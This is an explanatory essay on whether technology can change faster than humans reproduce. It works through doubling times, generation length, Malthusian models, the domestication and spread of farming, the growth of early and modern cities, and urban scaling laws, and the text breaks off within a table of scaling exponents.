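# Can technology change faster than humans reproduce? What farming, cities and computing show

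## What does it mean for technology to change faster than people reproduce?

Technological change is the invention, improvement and spread of tools and techniques. For most of the human past it was so slow that no one could have noticed it. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) begins its timeline with stone tools about 3.4 million years ago. Human ancestors took another 2.4 million years to control fire. Farming, writing and the wheel all appeared within the last 12,000 years, but still several thousand years apart. From about 1800, major inventions come much closer together.

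The pace of human reproduction has changed much less than the pace of technology. Children take most of two decades to grow up, and there is a limit to how fast a population can multiply. For most of history, people could have multiplied much faster than their techniques for feeding themselves improved. Whether technology now changes faster than people reproduce depends on what one compares. The claim might mean that output grows faster than a population can, that large changes arrive within one person's life, or that they arrive within the years it takes to bring up and train a successor.

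### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. A quantity that starts at N₀ and grows at a constant rate r reaches N₀e^(rt) after t years, so it has doubled when e^(rt) = 2. Solving for t gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

The doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the annual growth rate in percent. A village of 1,000 people growing at 2% a year has 2,000 people after 35 years and 4,000 after 70. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, even if it is slow. A population growing exponentially at 0.01% a year takes about 7,000 years to double.

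### The human time scales

Generation length is the average age at which parents have their children. Geneticists can estimate it for the distant past because older parents pass on a different mix of new mutations from younger ones. Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, measured this effect in 1,247 Icelandic families and applied it to 25.3 million genetic variants of known approximate age. They estimated an average of 26.9 years, with a standard error of 3.4. Fathers averaged 30.7 years and mothers 23.2, so the average needs to include both. *Generation Length*, a review of the concept, criticizes many researchers for leaving fathers out.

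The method has serious critics. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Limited role of generation time changes in driving the evolution*, made the same kind of inference separately from several pairs of mutation types and got conflicting results. One pair put the age of parents in the most recent period at under 23, while another suggested more than 40. Something besides parental age must have altered the mutations. The rises and falls that Wang and colleagues trace (a peak of 29.8 years some 38,000 years ago, a low of 24.9 about 6,400 years ago) therefore deserve little weight. The average is more reliable because it is close to what has been observed directly. *Ancient DNA reveals a family ossuary and long-distance migration* cites a cross-cultural survey in which the average age of mothers is 27.3 in industrialised nations and 25.6 among hunter-gatherers. A round figure of 27 years is accurate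 enough for what follows.

The reproductive ceiling is the fastest growth a human population can sustain by births alone. Nobody can derive it exactly from biology, so demographers look to the most fertile people with good records, the Hutterites, a Protestant sect living in isolated colonies in North America. They opposed birth control and strictly avoided it until the second half of the twentieth century. Married women born up to the early 1900s had about ten children each, according to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, and colony preachers checked the family records for consistency.

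Laing (1980), in *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate*, gives their natural increase (births minus deaths) as 41.5 per thousand in 1950. That is 4.15% a year, which doubles a population in about 17 years and triples it in 27. By 1971 the rate had dropped to about 35.5 per thousand, as women married later and had fewer children within marriage.

A people who married younger than the Hutterites, whose women married at 22 on average in 1950, might grow slightly faster than 4% a year. But subtracting the increase from Laing's birth rate of 45.9 per thousand leaves a death rate of only about 4 per thousand, which no society before modern medicine could have matched. The 4% ceiling is therefore generous for the past. INED's *All countries*, a table that the French demographic institute draws from United Nations projections, shows the world's population now growing far more slowly, at 0.83%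 a year, with 2.23 children per woman.

Change can also be measured against a whole lifetime, which is longer and has itself lengthened. World life expectancy at birth is now 73.8 years in the same table. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* reports that it was about 34 among the !Kung and the Hadza, two African foraging peoples. Many child deaths lowered that average, and adults could expect to live well past 34, but the difference is still large. People now see some of the change in their lifetimes only because they live longer.

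The time needed to raise and train a person varies with the work. *Protocol*, the 2009 plan of an influenza study on Hutterite colonies, describes schooling that generally ends at age 15, followed for young men by about two years of apprenticeship, for a total of about 17 years from birth. Raising and training a surgeon or a research chemist takes a decade more.

### How technology turned into people

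For most of history, economies were Malthusian, named after Thomas Robert Malthus, who described their logic in 1798. Suppose farmers in a valley learn to irrigate, so the same fields yield more food. Better-fed parents raise more surviving children. When these children grow up and work the same land, each extra worker adds less than the one before, and food per head falls. It keeps falling until parents raise just enough children to replace themselves. The valley then has more people, but they are about as poor as their great-grandparents were before irrigation.

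*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) models this loop. Output is Y = (AX)^α L^(1−α), where A is the level of technique, X the land, L the number of workers and α a number between 0 and 1. Income per worker is therefore y = (AX/L)^α, which falls as the number of workers grows. Each adult spends a fixed share γ of income on children, at a cost of ρ per child, and so raises n = γy/ρ of them. Because each child has a single parent in the model, the population is constant when n = 1, which happens at an income of ρ/γ, whatever the level of technique. The number of workers settles at (γ/ρ)^(1/α) × AX, so doubling A eventually doubles the population and leaves income per worker unchanged.

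The adjustment takes time. If α is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, and technique doubles overnight, income jumps by 41%. One generation later, there are 41% more adults than at the start, and income is only 19% above its original level. After three generations, about 80 years, there are 83% more adults than at the start, and income is only 4% above its original level.

What matters, then, is how often improvements come. If technique improves steadily, income in this model settles just high enough for births to keep up. Should technique double every 900 years, each adult needs to raise 1.02 surviving children per generation, and income hovers 2% above its resting level. Should it double every 15 years, each adult would have to raise about 3.5, or seven to a couple. The Hutterites at their peak only tripled in a generation. At that speed births cannot absorb the gains even if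 every family tries. (The loop can also fail much sooner, if richer parents simply stop having more children.)

Ashraf and Galor also tested the prediction across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the time since a region took up farming as a proxy for technology, and isolated its effect using the number of local wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. More advanced regions had denser populations but not significantly higher incomes. The estimated effect on income was about a tenth of the effect on density. Income figures for the year 1000 are mostly guesswork, so the lack of a significant income effect is weaker evidence than the effect on density, but the two together fit the theory well. Collins infers in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology* that technology can change a good deal while incomes stay flat, so one has to use population size to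 detect the change.

"Near subsistence" is only a rough description, however. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 and found no growth before 1600. Wages still moved a great deal in those centuries, because plague killed so many workers and left more land for the survivors. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that population growth pulled wages back only weakly, so wages could stay away from subsistence for long periods. The loop operated over many generations, and a person might not notice its effect in a lifetime.

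The limit that food places on population is clearest among foragers. Counts of living foraging peoples mostly show growth of 1–3% a year. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) point out that such rates would turn a band of 100 into billions in under 2,000 years, yet the long-run archaeological estimates they gathered lie mostly near 0.04%. They think that forager populations repeatedly grew fast and then crashed, and that radiocarbon dates are too coarse to show it. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Finland and Norway, which start in the 1550s, are consistent with this. Numbers there rose by 1–3% a year in good stretches. In one Finnish region a rapid rise ended in a collapse between 1645 and 1655, amid complaints of scarce game and hunger, though war had caused an earlier collapse. Food, rather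 than the birth rate, plainly held these populations down, and the food supply grew only as fast as the environment or technique allowed.

### Three thresholds

The income threshold is the point at which output grows faster than population can, so that income per person rises however many children people have. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) estimated that world product, the value of everything produced in a year, doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years at the end of the twentieth century. With a generation of 27 years, those doubling times are about 33 generations and a little over half a generation. In *The Fertility of Agricultural and Non-Agricultural Traditional Societies*, Bentley, Goldberg and Jasienska put long-run population growth at less than 0.01% a year for foragers and about 0.1% a year after agriculture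 began.

| What grows | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Generations per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager population, long run (Bentley and colleagues) | under 0.01% | over 6,900 years | over 250 |
| Population after farming began (Bentley and colleagues) | 0.1% | 690 years | 26 |
| World product, farming era (Hanson) | 0.08% | 900 years | 33 |
| World population today (INED) | 0.83% | 84 years | 3.1 |
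| Hutterites, 1950 (Laing) | 4.15% | 17 years | 0.63 |
| World product, about 2000 (Hanson) | 4.7% | 15 years | 0.56 |

By this reckoning, world output grew only slightly faster than the Hutterite population. It grew much faster than the actual world population, and that difference makes people richer. If an economy grows at 2% a year and its population stays steady, income per person doubles in 35 years, although more births could in principle have absorbed all of that growth. So the questions for the income threshold are when output began to grow faster than population, which happened within the last few centuries, and how much of the difference came from faster output rather than smaller families.

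The lifetime threshold concerns experience. Through most of history, according to Our World in Data, the technologies people got used to as children were still central to their lives in old age. By contrast, the Moon landing came 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, and many people lived through both. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead had already remarked in the early 1930s that important change now took less than a lifetime. But there is no unit for measuring how important a change is. The flight and the landing were also firsts, and years can pass before ordinary people use a new technology. Did the change to farming or to cities ever happen within one person's lifetime, and when did changes of that size begin to do so regularly?

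The training threshold is the strictest, at about 17 years for a farm apprentice and closer to 30 for a specialist. Societies have usually adopted new techniques partly by teaching them to the young, who then replace the old. If a trade changes substantially while its apprentices are still learning it, this no longer works, and people already working have to change what they do. One occupation can cross this threshold while the rest of the economy remains far from it, and average income may not reflect the change. Computing is the obvious place to check how much of the work changes in the time it takes to raise and train one new worker, and whether change that fast has spread beyond computing.

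## How long did the change to farming take?

People in southwest Asia became farmers in the millennia after 9700 BCE, and people in China, Mexico and several other regions did so independently. Wild plants had to become crops, the crops had to reach people who lived far away, and populations had to grow on the new food. These processes happened at different speeds, so whether anyone could have seen the change within a lifetime depends on the process.

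### Turning wild grasses into crops

When a wild wheat or barley plant ripens, its ear breaks into segments called spikelets, which drop to the ground and work their seeds into the soil. Botanists call this shattering. The ear of a domestic plant stays whole until someone threshes it. That suits a farmer, but in the wild such a plant would leave few offspring because its seeds do not scatter. Mutations in a handful of genes cause this difference between wild and domestic ears.

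When people gather ripe ears, store the grain and sow some of it the next year, shattering plants have already dropped part of their seed before the harvest. The harvest therefore contains a slightly higher proportion of seed from non-shattering plants than the field produced. If people do this every year, non-shattering plants eventually replace the shattering ones, even if nobody intends it. Archaeologists can trace this change in charred remains because a spikelet that fell by itself has a smooth scar where it joined the ear, while one torn off by threshing has a rough scar.

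*Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates that most specialists accept for southwest Asia. Large grains, which archaeologists have usually taken as a sign of cultivation, appear at many sites between 9700 and 8700 BCE. Non-shattering ears become dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BCE. The gap is 1,200 to 3,400 years, or 44 to 126 generations. Between the midpoints of the two periods, it is 2,300 years, or about 85 generations.

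A short calculation shows how weak the selection must have been if it took that long. Wheat and barley mostly fertilise themselves, so one can treat the non-shattering plants as a separate line. Let the ratio of non-shattering to shattering plants grow by a factor of 1 + s each year. To go from 1% of the field to 99%, the ratio has to rise 9,801-fold, which takes

t = ln 9,801 / ln(1 + s) ≈ 9.19 / ln(1 + s) years.

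The value of s is 0.4% if t is 2,300 years, 4.7% if t is 200 years, and 58% if t is 20 years. The archaeobotanist Gordon Hillman and his colleague Stuart Davies concluded from experiments with wild einkorn, a kind of wheat, that domestication could have taken only 20 to 200 years. If the accepted dates are right, selection was at least ten times weaker than the experiments suggest it could have been.

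The way people harvested and sowed may have slowed the change. If people cut the ears while they are still green, they collect both the plants that would shed their ripe seed and those that would keep it, so neither kind gains an advantage. Some barley remains from el-Hemmeh, a site in southern Jordan, have torn scars that may come from harvesting green ears. People who gather mainly from wild stands and sow only now and then also exert little selection. Whitlam and colleagues studied the weeds mixed in with the cereals at el-Hemmeh and at Sharara, 25 km away. Weeds with a long flowering season recover better when people till the soil. The early weeds at both sites resemble those of untilled wild stands, so people there were not ploughing or hoeing a field every year.

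The large early grains are also poor evidence of breeding. Whitlam and colleagues measured carbon isotopes in single grains, which indicate how much water a plant had while the grain was filling. Larger grains had generally grown in wetter conditions. The relationship is weak, with water accounting for about a quarter of the variation in barley grain size at el-Hemmeh. Barley at Sharara was smaller although it had more water, so inherited differences mattered too. But if a wet season could make a grain look domestic, the first large grains do not mark the start of domestication. In that case, the 85 generations cover the time people managed wild cereals before domestic ones took over, and the genetic change may have taken only part of it.

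Zvi Peleg, Shahal Abbo and Avi Gopher think the change was quick. Their paper *When half is more than the whole* (2022) starts from a discovery about emmer, the wild ancestor of most modern wheat. Emmer has two copies of the main shattering gene, one in each of its two sets of chromosomes. When a mutation disables only one copy, the upper half of the ear shatters and the lower half holds, so a single plant can leave both smooth scars (from the upper half) and rough ones (from the lower). The mixture in a storeroom then depends on when people harvested, because an early harvest brings in both halves and a late one mostly the lower. It also depends on the weather. After a few days of heat in April 2021, Peleg and colleagues saw extensive stands of half-shattered ears on Mount Gilboa in Israel. They conclude that a rising share of rough scars over the centuries cannot show how fast selection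 was working.

Peleg and colleagues base their positive case on peas, lentils and other legumes. Most seeds of the wild plants lie dormant after sowing, and experiments suggest that growing them is not worthwhile until someone has found a mutant that sprouts readily. Peleg and colleagues therefore argue that people domesticated legumes before cultivating them, probably on purpose, and they see no reason why cereals in the same region should have taken thousands of years longer.

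Whitlam and colleagues partly answer the objection with a test on emmer that uses the angle of the scar, which is flat in wild emmer and lifted in domestic emmer. None of the early emmer at either site has lifted scars, but most of the later emmer at el-Hemmeh does. Barley also changes from wild to domestic there, and half-shattering ears are mostly a problem for wheat, because a single mutation can keep a whole barley ear intact. But nobody lived at el-Hemmeh between about 8700 and 7500 BCE, a gap of 44 generations. The crops were wild before the gap and domestic after it, so the switch could have taken all of that time or just a few generations.

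The dissent seriously weakens the account of slow, steady selection, at least for wheat, but it includes no dated example of fast domestication. Even if some community made the genetic change within a century, people across the region had harvested wild cereals for over a thousand years before domestic ears became the norm.

The change to farming took similarly long in North China. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller, 2024) dates the domestication of millet there from 8300 to 4300 BC, a span of 148 generations. It estimates that domestication raised the yield of foxtail millet about twelvefold. If that increase was spread evenly over the 4,000 years, yields doubled every 1,100 years, or rose 1.7% per generation.

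Later crops seem to have changed faster. Rye, for example, began as a weed in fields of other grains. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* (Fuller, Denham and colleagues, 2025) compares crops by how much the average of a trait, such as seed width, shifts each year relative to the trait's normal spread. Former field weeds changed faster than crops such as squash, which people first domesticated around their camps. Fuller and colleagues think conscious selection probably played a part. The people who took up rye were already farmers and knew what they wanted from a crop, whereas the first cultivators could not have foreseen the results of their habits.

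### How farming crossed a continent

Once crops had been domesticated, other people could grow them without repeating the process. Farming reached Europe from Anatolia, in modern Turkey. Around 1970, the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza worked out how fast it spread and explained the speed with a model they called the wave of advance.

At the edge of the farmed area there is spare land, so farming families there grow quickly. When the children grow up, some of them settle a little further out, where they too find spare land. The edge moves outward at a steady speed, which in the simplest version of the model is

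v = d √(r/T)

where r is the growth rate of the population at the edge, T is the generation length and d is the typical distance between the homes of parents and their grown children (strictly, the root of the mean squared distance). Say that the population grows at 3% a year, a generation is 27 years and children settle 30 km away. Then v = 30 × √(0.03/27), which is 1 km a year. Because of the square root, population growth has to quadruple for the speed to double.

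Researchers estimate the actual speed by plotting the earliest farming date at each site against its distance from a presumed starting point. In *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*, Fort, Pareta and Sørensen (2018) report 0.9–1.0 km a year for most of Europe. That is about 27 km per generation, so farming would need some 110 generations to cross 3,000 km. For Scandinavia, they used 63 sites and found only 0.44–0.66 km a year, which they attribute to slower population growth. Radiocarbon dates from the first century of Scandinavian farming imply growth of 0.7–1.9% a year. With the same 30 km moves, the formula above gives 0.5–0.8 km a year for that growth rate.

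Fort and colleagues also point out that such a wave has a speed limit. However many children the farmers have, the edge cannot advance further in one generation than the furthest anyone moves. For people travelling overland before modern transport, the limit is roughly 3 km a year.

All this assumes that families carried farming with them. If foragers had copied their neighbours instead, it could have spread much faster. Ancient DNA largely confirms the assumption for Europe, since early farmers in Germany, Hungary and Spain had over 90% Anatolian ancestry. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated the spread person by person and compared the results with the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans. In the simulation that matched best, farmers and foragers hardly ever had children together, and fewer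 than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any year.

From the speed of the wave alone, Fort and colleagues could conclude only that every ten pioneer farmers in Scandinavia brought in fewer than eight foragers. LaPolice and colleagues found that this limit is so loose because realistic amounts of learning hardly alter the speed, though they leave a clear mark on ancestry. In Europe, then, the most important technology of its age spread about as fast as farming families could multiply and move, because human reproduction drove its spread.

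The spread of farming also halted for long periods, which the average speed does not show. In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025), Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues describe how the farming frontier stayed just south of Scandinavia from about 5200 BC until about 4000 BC. Foragers lived within reach of farmers for those 44 generations, and there is plenty of evidence of contact between them in the last few centuries of that period. The foragers almost certainly knew about farming but did not take it up, and when it moved north it came mostly with new people.

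### Foragers and farmers in the same region

What happened after farmers arrived is the main subject of the same study. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues adapted equations that ecologists use for competing species. With H foragers and F farmers, the model is

dH/dt = aH(1 − H/K₁) − bHF

dF/dt = gF(1 − F/K₂) + ηbHF − cHF

The first term in each line is ordinary growth, at rates a and g, which slows as the group nears the largest number the land can support (K₁ or K₂). Immigration counts towards the farmers' growth. The product HF reflects how often the groups meet. Contact reduces the number of foragers at a rate b, through violence, disease, loss of hunting grounds or departure, and a fraction η of the foragers lost become farmers. Contact also reduces the number of farmers, at a rate c.

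The researchers ran the model with many combinations of values and kept those that reproduced the pattern of radiocarbon dates in three regions of about 50,000 square kilometres each. They counted time from 100 years before the earliest farming date in each region, when the model has roughly one farmer for every seven foragers.

| Region | Farmers outnumber foragers after | Generations | Foragers gone after | Generations |
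|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 years | 6 | 341 years | 13 |
| Kyushu, Japan | 417 years | 15 | 523 years | 19 |
| Denmark | 458 years | 17 | 735 years | 27 |

These figures are averages over the simulations that fit the data, which consist of only 58 to 102 dates per region. The Danish figure for the end of foraging is probably too low, because foragers were still present at the end of the study period in more than half of the simulations. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues also kept climate constant and considered only outcomes in which farmers prevail, so their model can estimate how long farmers took to replace foragers but can't test whether that replacement was inevitable. The differences between regions are still informative. Foragers began with a similar numerical advantage in eastern Iberia and Denmark, but they lost their majority in six generations in eastern Iberia and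 kept it for seventeen in Denmark.

### What farming did to population

Many archaeologists believe that farming set off a burst of population growth, called the Neolithic (early farming) demographic transition. Settled mothers ate more starch and walked less, so they could conceive again sooner after a birth, and cereal porridge let them wean babies earlier. Births rose first, but deaths later caught up as villages became crowded, and growth faded.

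The main evidence comes from cemeteries. A growing population has many young people relative to old ones, so a larger share of its dead are young. Archaeologists therefore calculate what fraction of skeletons aged five and over died between 5 and 19. They leave out younger children because cemeteries tend to contain too few of them. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, did this for 101 European cemeteries and dated each one relative to the arrival of farming nearby. The typical fraction was 0.164 among foragers and 0.268 among farmers. The rise suggests about 720 years of growth, or 27 generations. Skeletons are scarce, though, especially from just before farming arrived, and the length of this growth is much less certain than the difference between foragers and farmers.

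Downey and colleagues also counted radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable rubbish. This method gives a shorter boom. Population grew by an average of 0.172% a year for about 420 years, enough to double, and then shrank by a fifth over about 840 years. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that the population of the central Mediterranean rose when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked some 600 years later. A boom of 15 to 27 generations therefore seems a fair estimate for Europe.

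Yet over longer periods, contrary to common belief, farming seems not to have sped up population growth. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, analysed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago the population there grew by 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years, or 63 generations. Published rates for Australia, North America as a whole and the early farmers of Europe were all close to this.

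The two results can be reconciled by averaging the European boom with the decline that followed. Growth of 0.172% a year for 420 years, then −0.024% a year for 840 years, averages 0.041% a year, the same as in Wyoming and Colorado. This match is not independent confirmation, because the European rate that Zahid and colleagues use comes from the same research group as the boom estimate. Farming could have caused a population surge in each region it reached without changing the average growth rate over several thousand years.

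Such an average can also miss a large rise in population. Zahid and colleagues give every date equal weight, whether it comes from a camp or a village, but Downey and colleagues estimate that a farming settlement held between two and eight times as many people as a forager one. A single fourfold increase in population, spread over 7,000 years, adds only 0.02% a year to the growth rate. Forager and farming populations may also have grown at the same rate for different reasons. Foragers depended on what their environment yielded, as Tallavaara and Jørgensen stress, while farmers could raise the food supply themselves.

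Zahid and colleagues show that births and deaths must have nearly balanced. They calculate that, with death rates like those of recent foragers, 4.11 births per woman give growth of 0.04% a year and 4.15 give 0.08%, so one extra child among every 25 women is enough to double the growth rate. Some cemetery studies suggest that women had about two more births each after the change to farming. If so, deaths must have risen almost as much, and fairly soon, or the population would have grown extremely fast.

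Foraging populations also had booms. Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth*, note that populations on nearly every continent had periods of rapid growth, whatever their source of food. In their model, people have a stock of possible improvements and adopt one when crowding begins to hurt. Growth speeds up, then slows until the next improvement. The model predicts a boom after the arrival of farming, but also after any other large gain in food.

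### What a person could have noticed

The dispute over scars on spikelets also bears on whether people saw their own crops being domesticated. Suppose someone in southwest Asia brought in fifty harvests, starting when half the plants in the field were non-shattering, which is when their share rises fastest. With the 0.4% advantage that the accepted dates imply, the share would have risen from 50% to 55%, and nobody would have distinguished that from the ordinary differences between fields. With the 4.7% advantage of a 200-year domestication, it would have risen to 91%, and everyone who threshed grain would have noticed.

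The other slow changes were just as hard to see. A millet grower's yields improved by 1.7% in a generation, far less than the difference between a wet year and a dry one. At the pace of the European boom, a village of 200 people would gain nine or ten people in a generation, and at the pace of the long decline that followed, it would lose one or two.

On the frontier, however, farmers arrived with a complete set of crops, animals and skills. A forager could see a forest clearing become a field within a few seasons. The wider change was slower, but people could sometimes see it within a lifetime. If the ratio of farmers to foragers in eastern Iberia grew at a constant rate until the two groups were equal in number, it doubled about every 60 years, so an old person there would have remembered a time with half as many farmers for every forager. On the same assumption, the ratio in Denmark doubled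 about every 160 years.

Population growth also took longer to follow where people domesticated a crop themselves than where they adopted one that was already domesticated. In north China, Stevens and colleagues find that the number of settlements first rose sharply between 5000 and 4000 BC, at least 3,300 years after millet domestication began, and that most of the growth came once the crops were fully domesticated. Migrants brought fully domesticated rice to Kyushu, where *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates the change in population growth to about 100 years after the first signs of rice farming, or a little under four generations.

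## How long did the change to cities take?

The first cities grew up in Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq and eastern Syria, around 4000 BC. Farmers there had already lived in villages for thousands of years. For almost six thousand years after that, most people in the world still lived in the countryside. The rise of cities in Mesopotamia took longer than a lifetime, but many people in China have seen their country go from mostly rural to mostly urban.

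### The urban revolution

The archaeologist Childe (1950) gave the first change to cities its name in *The Urban Revolution*. By "revolution" he meant the end point of a gradual change in economy and society, not a sudden upheaval. It would appear as a bend in the population curve if population records existed.

Childe explained the change by the food surplus, the food farmers grow beyond their own needs. A typical early farming village in Europe held 200 to 400 people. Villages stayed small because, without carts or roads, farmers had to live within walking distance of their fields. When a village's population outgrew the land within reach, some people left and founded another village. Nearly everyone had to help get food, because the surplus was too small to feed a full-time potter or priest.

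Irrigation along the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus increased the food surplus, and boats made it easy to carry grain to a few centres. Farmers gave part of their harvest as tax or tithe to a temple or a king, and this food supported craftsmen, merchants, officials and priests. Childe estimated that the Sumerian cities of southern Mesopotamia had 7,000 to 20,000 people each, and that the first cities were ten times as large as any known early farming village. His ten criteria for a city begin with size and also include full-time specialists, monumental public buildings and a ruling class.

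A larger surplus does not explain why the first city dwellers stayed together. Ur (2014), in *Households and the Emergence of Cities*, points out that traditional villages usually split when quarrels get out of hand, and that they do so at much the same size in different cultures. Ur suggests that city dwellers organised the city as a larger household, extending an institution they already knew. The archaeologist Michael E. Smith (2013), in *The Urban Revolution now online*, considers the result radically new and calls it the greatest social transformation in the history of the species. Both can be right, since a long series of small extensions can produce a society that the people who began it would not recognise.

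The dates allow for such a series. McMahon (2019), in *Early Urbanism in Northern Mesopotamia*, dates the rise of cities in the north to two phases that together run from about 4200 to 3600 BC, or 22 generations, though she warns that the dates are still shifting. Uruk, the southern site most accounts name as the oldest city, covered about 250 hectares. Portugali (2023), in *Schrödinger's What is Life?*, counts some 5,000 years, or about 185 generations, between the beginning of farming and the first urban societies. Domestic cereals had become the norm in southwest Asia by around 6300 BC at the latest, and even after that, another 78 to 100 generations passed before the northern cities.

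Portugali also argues that the idea of the city was already old when it spread. People at Çatalhöyük, in Anatolia, had lived in a city-like settlement about 3,000 years earlier, and he thinks later societies drew on a collective memory of such places. That memory would have had to last 110 generations, which seems unlikely. Still, the site is good evidence that farmers could live together in large numbers long before they usually did.

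### Why early cities needed migrants

*Entropic Cities* (Algaze, Emberling and colleagues, 2018) describes the growth of ancient cities as a paradox, because crowding spread epidemic diseases and poor sanitation made many residents chronically ill. If deaths outnumber births, a city can grow only by drawing people in from outside, and McMahon finds that the early northern cities did absorb immigrants from a wide area.

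Nobody recorded births and deaths at Uruk, so any estimate of the problem's size is a guess. Suppose a city of 20,000 has 35 births and 45 deaths a year for every thousand people. It loses 200 people a year, and without newcomers it would shrink by half in 69 years. Now suppose the villages around it grow by 0.1% a year, the long-run rate for farming populations that Bentley and colleagues give. Replacing the city's losses then takes the entire natural increase of 200,000 villagers. At these rates, the whole population shrinks if more than one person in eleven lives in the city.

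This may be one reason why so few people lived in towns for so long. Another was the difficulty of supplying them. Van der Leeuw explains in *Are cities resilient?* (2018) that the more people live in one place, the further they have to go for food and fuel, and the more energy they spend getting them. He thinks energy limited the size of cities until people began to burn fossil fuels on a large scale after 1800.

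It is less clear why villagers moved to the first cities. The New York Review of Books compared two recent answers. Monica Smith imagines the first citizens as contented people who enjoyed festivals and shopping, while James Scott imagines them as sick, subjugated and desperate to leave. If Scott is right, some of the migration may have been forced. The fragmentary archaeological evidence does not settle the question.

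### The modern change

In 1800, probably only a few per cent of the world's people lived in towns and cities. The share passed half around 2007, less than eight generations later. The United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) puts the share at 57.8% in 2025.

Those recent figures rely on each country's own definition of urban. In Denmark a settlement can qualify with 200 inhabitants, while Japan requires 50,000. The 2025 edition therefore adds a uniform definition, which divides the world into one-kilometre squares. A city is a cluster of squares with at least 1,500 people in each and at least 50,000 in total. A town needs at least 300 people per square and at least 5,000 in total.

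| Share of world population | 1950 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Urban, by national definitions | 29% | 58% |
| In cities | 20% | 45% |
| In cities and dense towns | 43% | 58% |
| In cities and all towns | 60% | 81% |

Humanity became mostly urban before 1950 if towns count as urban. If only cities count, it still is not, and the United Nations expects them to hold only 48% of people by 2050. The number of city dwellers rose from about 500 million in 1950 to 3.7 billion in 2025. That is growth of 2.7% a year, or a doubling every 26 years, which is about one generation. Between 2015 and 2025, about 400 of the world's 12,000 cities grew by more than 4% a year, faster than any population can sustain by births alone.

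China changed faster than the world as a whole. Its economic reforms began in 1978, and the share of its people living in urban areas rose from 20.6% at the 1982 census to 63.8% in 2020. That rise took 38 years, or 1.4 generations. A comparable rise took more than a century in England, the first country to industrialise. From 1982 to 2020, China's ratio of urban to rural people doubled about every 14 years. In eastern Iberia, the fastest of the three regions that Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues studied, the ratio of farmers to foragers took about 60 years to double.

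Part of China's urban growth came from officials reclassifying rural places as urban. According to the United Nations, this was the largest contributor before 2000, and China's definition of "urban" has become broader since then. Migration from the countryside has since become the main cause. Between 2010 and 2020 it accounted for 56% of urban growth, reclassification for 26%, and births in excess of deaths for 18%. Chinese cities still depend on migrants because their residents have few children, whereas Uruk depended on them because its residents probably died young.

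### Inventing a way of life and copying it

The people who built the first cities had no example to follow. They had to work out how to store grain for thousands of people, keep accounts, settle disputes between strangers and persuade farmers to support people who did not farm. A society that already knows of cities can copy their solutions or hire people who understand them.

Even on a generous count, only a few societies seem to have invented the city, and all the others had a model to copy. Childe thought that every city in the Old World might descend from those of Egypt, Mesopotamia and the Indus, and that the Maya of Central America invented theirs separately about three thousand years later. McMahon would add northern Mesopotamia, since its cities were as old as Uruk and did not grow under southern influence.

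Copying was often slow too. People on the Balikh and the upper Euphrates had contact with the first northern cities, just to their east, but built none of their own until the third millennium BC. The delay lasted many centuries, much like the long halt of farming south of Scandinavia. Knowing about cities was evidently not enough, because a community also needed a food surplus, transport and some authority that could collect and distribute grain, and it had to develop these largely on its own land.

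The Chinese had built great cities for millennia, but after 1978 they copied a society in which most people live in cities. By then, other countries had already developed the factories, fertilisers, power stations and sewers that this requires, and China could buy or imitate all of them within a few years. The 38 years therefore measure how fast a large country can adopt a known way of life, which is a different process from the one that took thousands of years before Uruk.

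### The claim that cities speed up change

So far the city has been something that changes. A well-known theory holds that it is also a cause, because people in larger cities meet more often, exchange more ideas and so invent more. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected data on hundreds of cities, mainly in the United States but also in China and Europe, and compared totals such as wages and patents with population. The totals roughly follow a power law:

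Y = Y₀N^β

Here N is the city's population, Y is the total being measured and Y₀ is a constant. A city with ten times the population has ten times the total if the exponent β is 1, and more than ten times the total if β is above 1, which is called superlinear scaling.

| Quantity | β | Total in a city ten times as large | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents, US 2001 | 1.27 | 18.6 times | +86% |
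| Serious crimes, US 2003 | 1.16 | 14.5 times | +45% |
| Economic output, China 2002 | 1.15 | 14.1 times | +41% |
| Wages, US 2002 | 1.12 | 13.2 times | +32% |
| Housing, US 1990 | 1.00 | 10 times | none |
| Road surface, Germany 2002 | 0.83 | 6.8 times | −32% |

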